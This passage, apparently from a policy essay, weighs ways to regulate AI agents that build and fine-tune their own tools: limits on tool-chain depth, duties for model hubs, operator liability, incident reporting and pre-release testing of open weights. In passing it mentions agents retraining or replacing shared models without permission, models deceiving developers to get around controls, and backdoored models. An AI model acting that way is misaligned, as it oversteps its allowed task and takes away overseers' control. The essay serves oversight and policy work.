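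A limit on layers of self-built tools would target compounding more directly. Suppose a tool has depth 1 if an agent builds it using only tools made by people, depth 2 if building it requires a depth-1 tool, and so on. The email sorter has depth 1. If an agent builds a data cleaner and uses it to train a better sorter, the cleaner has depth 1 and the new sorter has depth 2. The company could require a person to approve any tool deeper than 2.

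A limit on chain depth would make a person check the chain before faults or capability gains could pass through many generations. It needs reliable lineage records, though, and depth is a crude measure. A simple spelling corrector used once to clean the training data would add a layer to every later model. A model trained in one step to break into computers has a depth of only 1, so the limit would not catch it.

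A depth limit adds little work for a small developer if the registry calculates depth automatically and few tools exceed the limit. But an operator using a private computer could erase the lineage and present every tool as depth 1. A compute cap is easier to enforce if the operator rents chips from a cloud company, but ten hours on a chip the operator owns would go unnoticed.

### Duties for registries and hubs

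Registries are attractive to regulate because many agents depend on each one. A regulator could require a registry to record each tool's publisher and lineage and the version each caller used, and to withdraw faulty tools and warn their callers. If the email sorter fails, the registry can then warn all 200 agents at once.

A requirement that the registry guarantee every tool is safe would be much harder to meet. Ten minutes of human review for each of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face would take about 320,000 hours, or a year of work for around 160 people. Automated checks would produce too many false alarms to replace the reviewers entirely. Hubs might respond by accepting uploads only from large, well-known companies, which would hurt independent developers and researchers.

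A lighter duty seems more practical. A public hub can require basic lineage records, quickly remove files it knows to be harmful, and look more closely at the few tools that reach many users or hold powerful permissions. An internal registry with a dozen tools could meet the same standard with a spreadsheet. A large hub would have to pay for software, and a small developer would spend a few extra minutes on each upload if the training program fills in most of the record.

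These duties have some effect on open-weight models that people run privately, because most people download them from a hub. The hub can warn a downloader that a model has a backdoor, but it can't delete the downloaded copy and has no record of tools that an agent later builds and keeps on the same computer.

### Making the operator liable

Under a liability rule, the company that runs an agent would have to pay for harm caused by the tools the agent builds. The company profits from the agent's work and chose its permissions, so it can usually do more to prevent the harm than the developer of the original model, who may not know that the fine-tuned version exists. A liability rule also means that a regulator doesn't have to decide in advance which tools are dangerous.

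A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is at most $2,000 a year, so almost no safety measure would be worth the money to its owners.

Compulsory insurance would bring the start-up's costs closer to the real risk, though premiums might be high because insurers have little data on what self-built tools do. A fair scheme would charge much less for an email classifier than for a tool that can send payments or attack networks, so that the smallest developers don't pay for risks that come mainly from others.

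Lawyers would also have to work out who is responsible for errors. If the email sorter makes an error and another agent then pays a false refund, the fault could lie with the base model's developer, the company, the registry or whoever wrote the refund tool. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when the company built and ran the tools itself, but harder when several companies' agents share a registry.

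Unlike a test at release, liability applies in principle to someone who runs an open-weight model at home. In practice, the victim has to find that person and prove which model caused the harm. Criminals who expect not to be caught won't be deterred. Holding the original developer liable instead would give victims someone to sue, but it might discourage companies from releasing open weights, including for safe uses.

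### Reporting incidents before they become disasters

Incident reports are probably the cheapest of these measures. They would give regulators evidence on how often agents in ordinary companies retrain or replace models without permission, which Irregular's experiments didn't measure.

California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. An agent that openly replaces a shared model because it thinks it is fixing a bug wouldn't meet that definition.

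A separate scheme for near misses could collect such cases. The email company might report that an agent changed a model outside its assigned task, that a withdrawn tool stayed in use, or that a fault passed into another model through that model's training data. Filling in a short form would take perhaps an hour. Reports would have to be confidential at first because they may reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. Companies would also need some protection from punishment for minor mistakes they report promptly.

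However, people can report only what they notice. The sorter with the broken complaints folder could run for months without anyone recognising an incident. Growth in capability isn't an incident either, so a regulator could learn from reports that something had already gone wrong, but would often miss an agent that was becoming dangerous and hadn't yet done any harm. Someone running an open-weight model privately is unlikely to report anything, though the victims or a security firm might.

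### Open weights and the last chance to test

Rules that depend on the operator's cooperation will not reach everyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Regulators and developers lose real control once the weights become public. OpenAI's framework reflects this by calling for safety tests to include fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights.

Testing should therefore include the pipeline described here. In a secure environment, the developer would give a capable agent the model, a chip and a dangerous goal, and see how good a specialist the agent could train. At about $30 an attempt, a large developer could afford thousands of attempts. A small developer could afford a few dozen, or could use a public institute's results if the developer released a model similar to one already tested.

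The result would gradually go out of date because the agents that people use to fine-tune the released weights keep improving. A model that no agent could turn into a dangerous specialist in January might be easy to turn into one by December, and by then the developer could no longer take back the copies.
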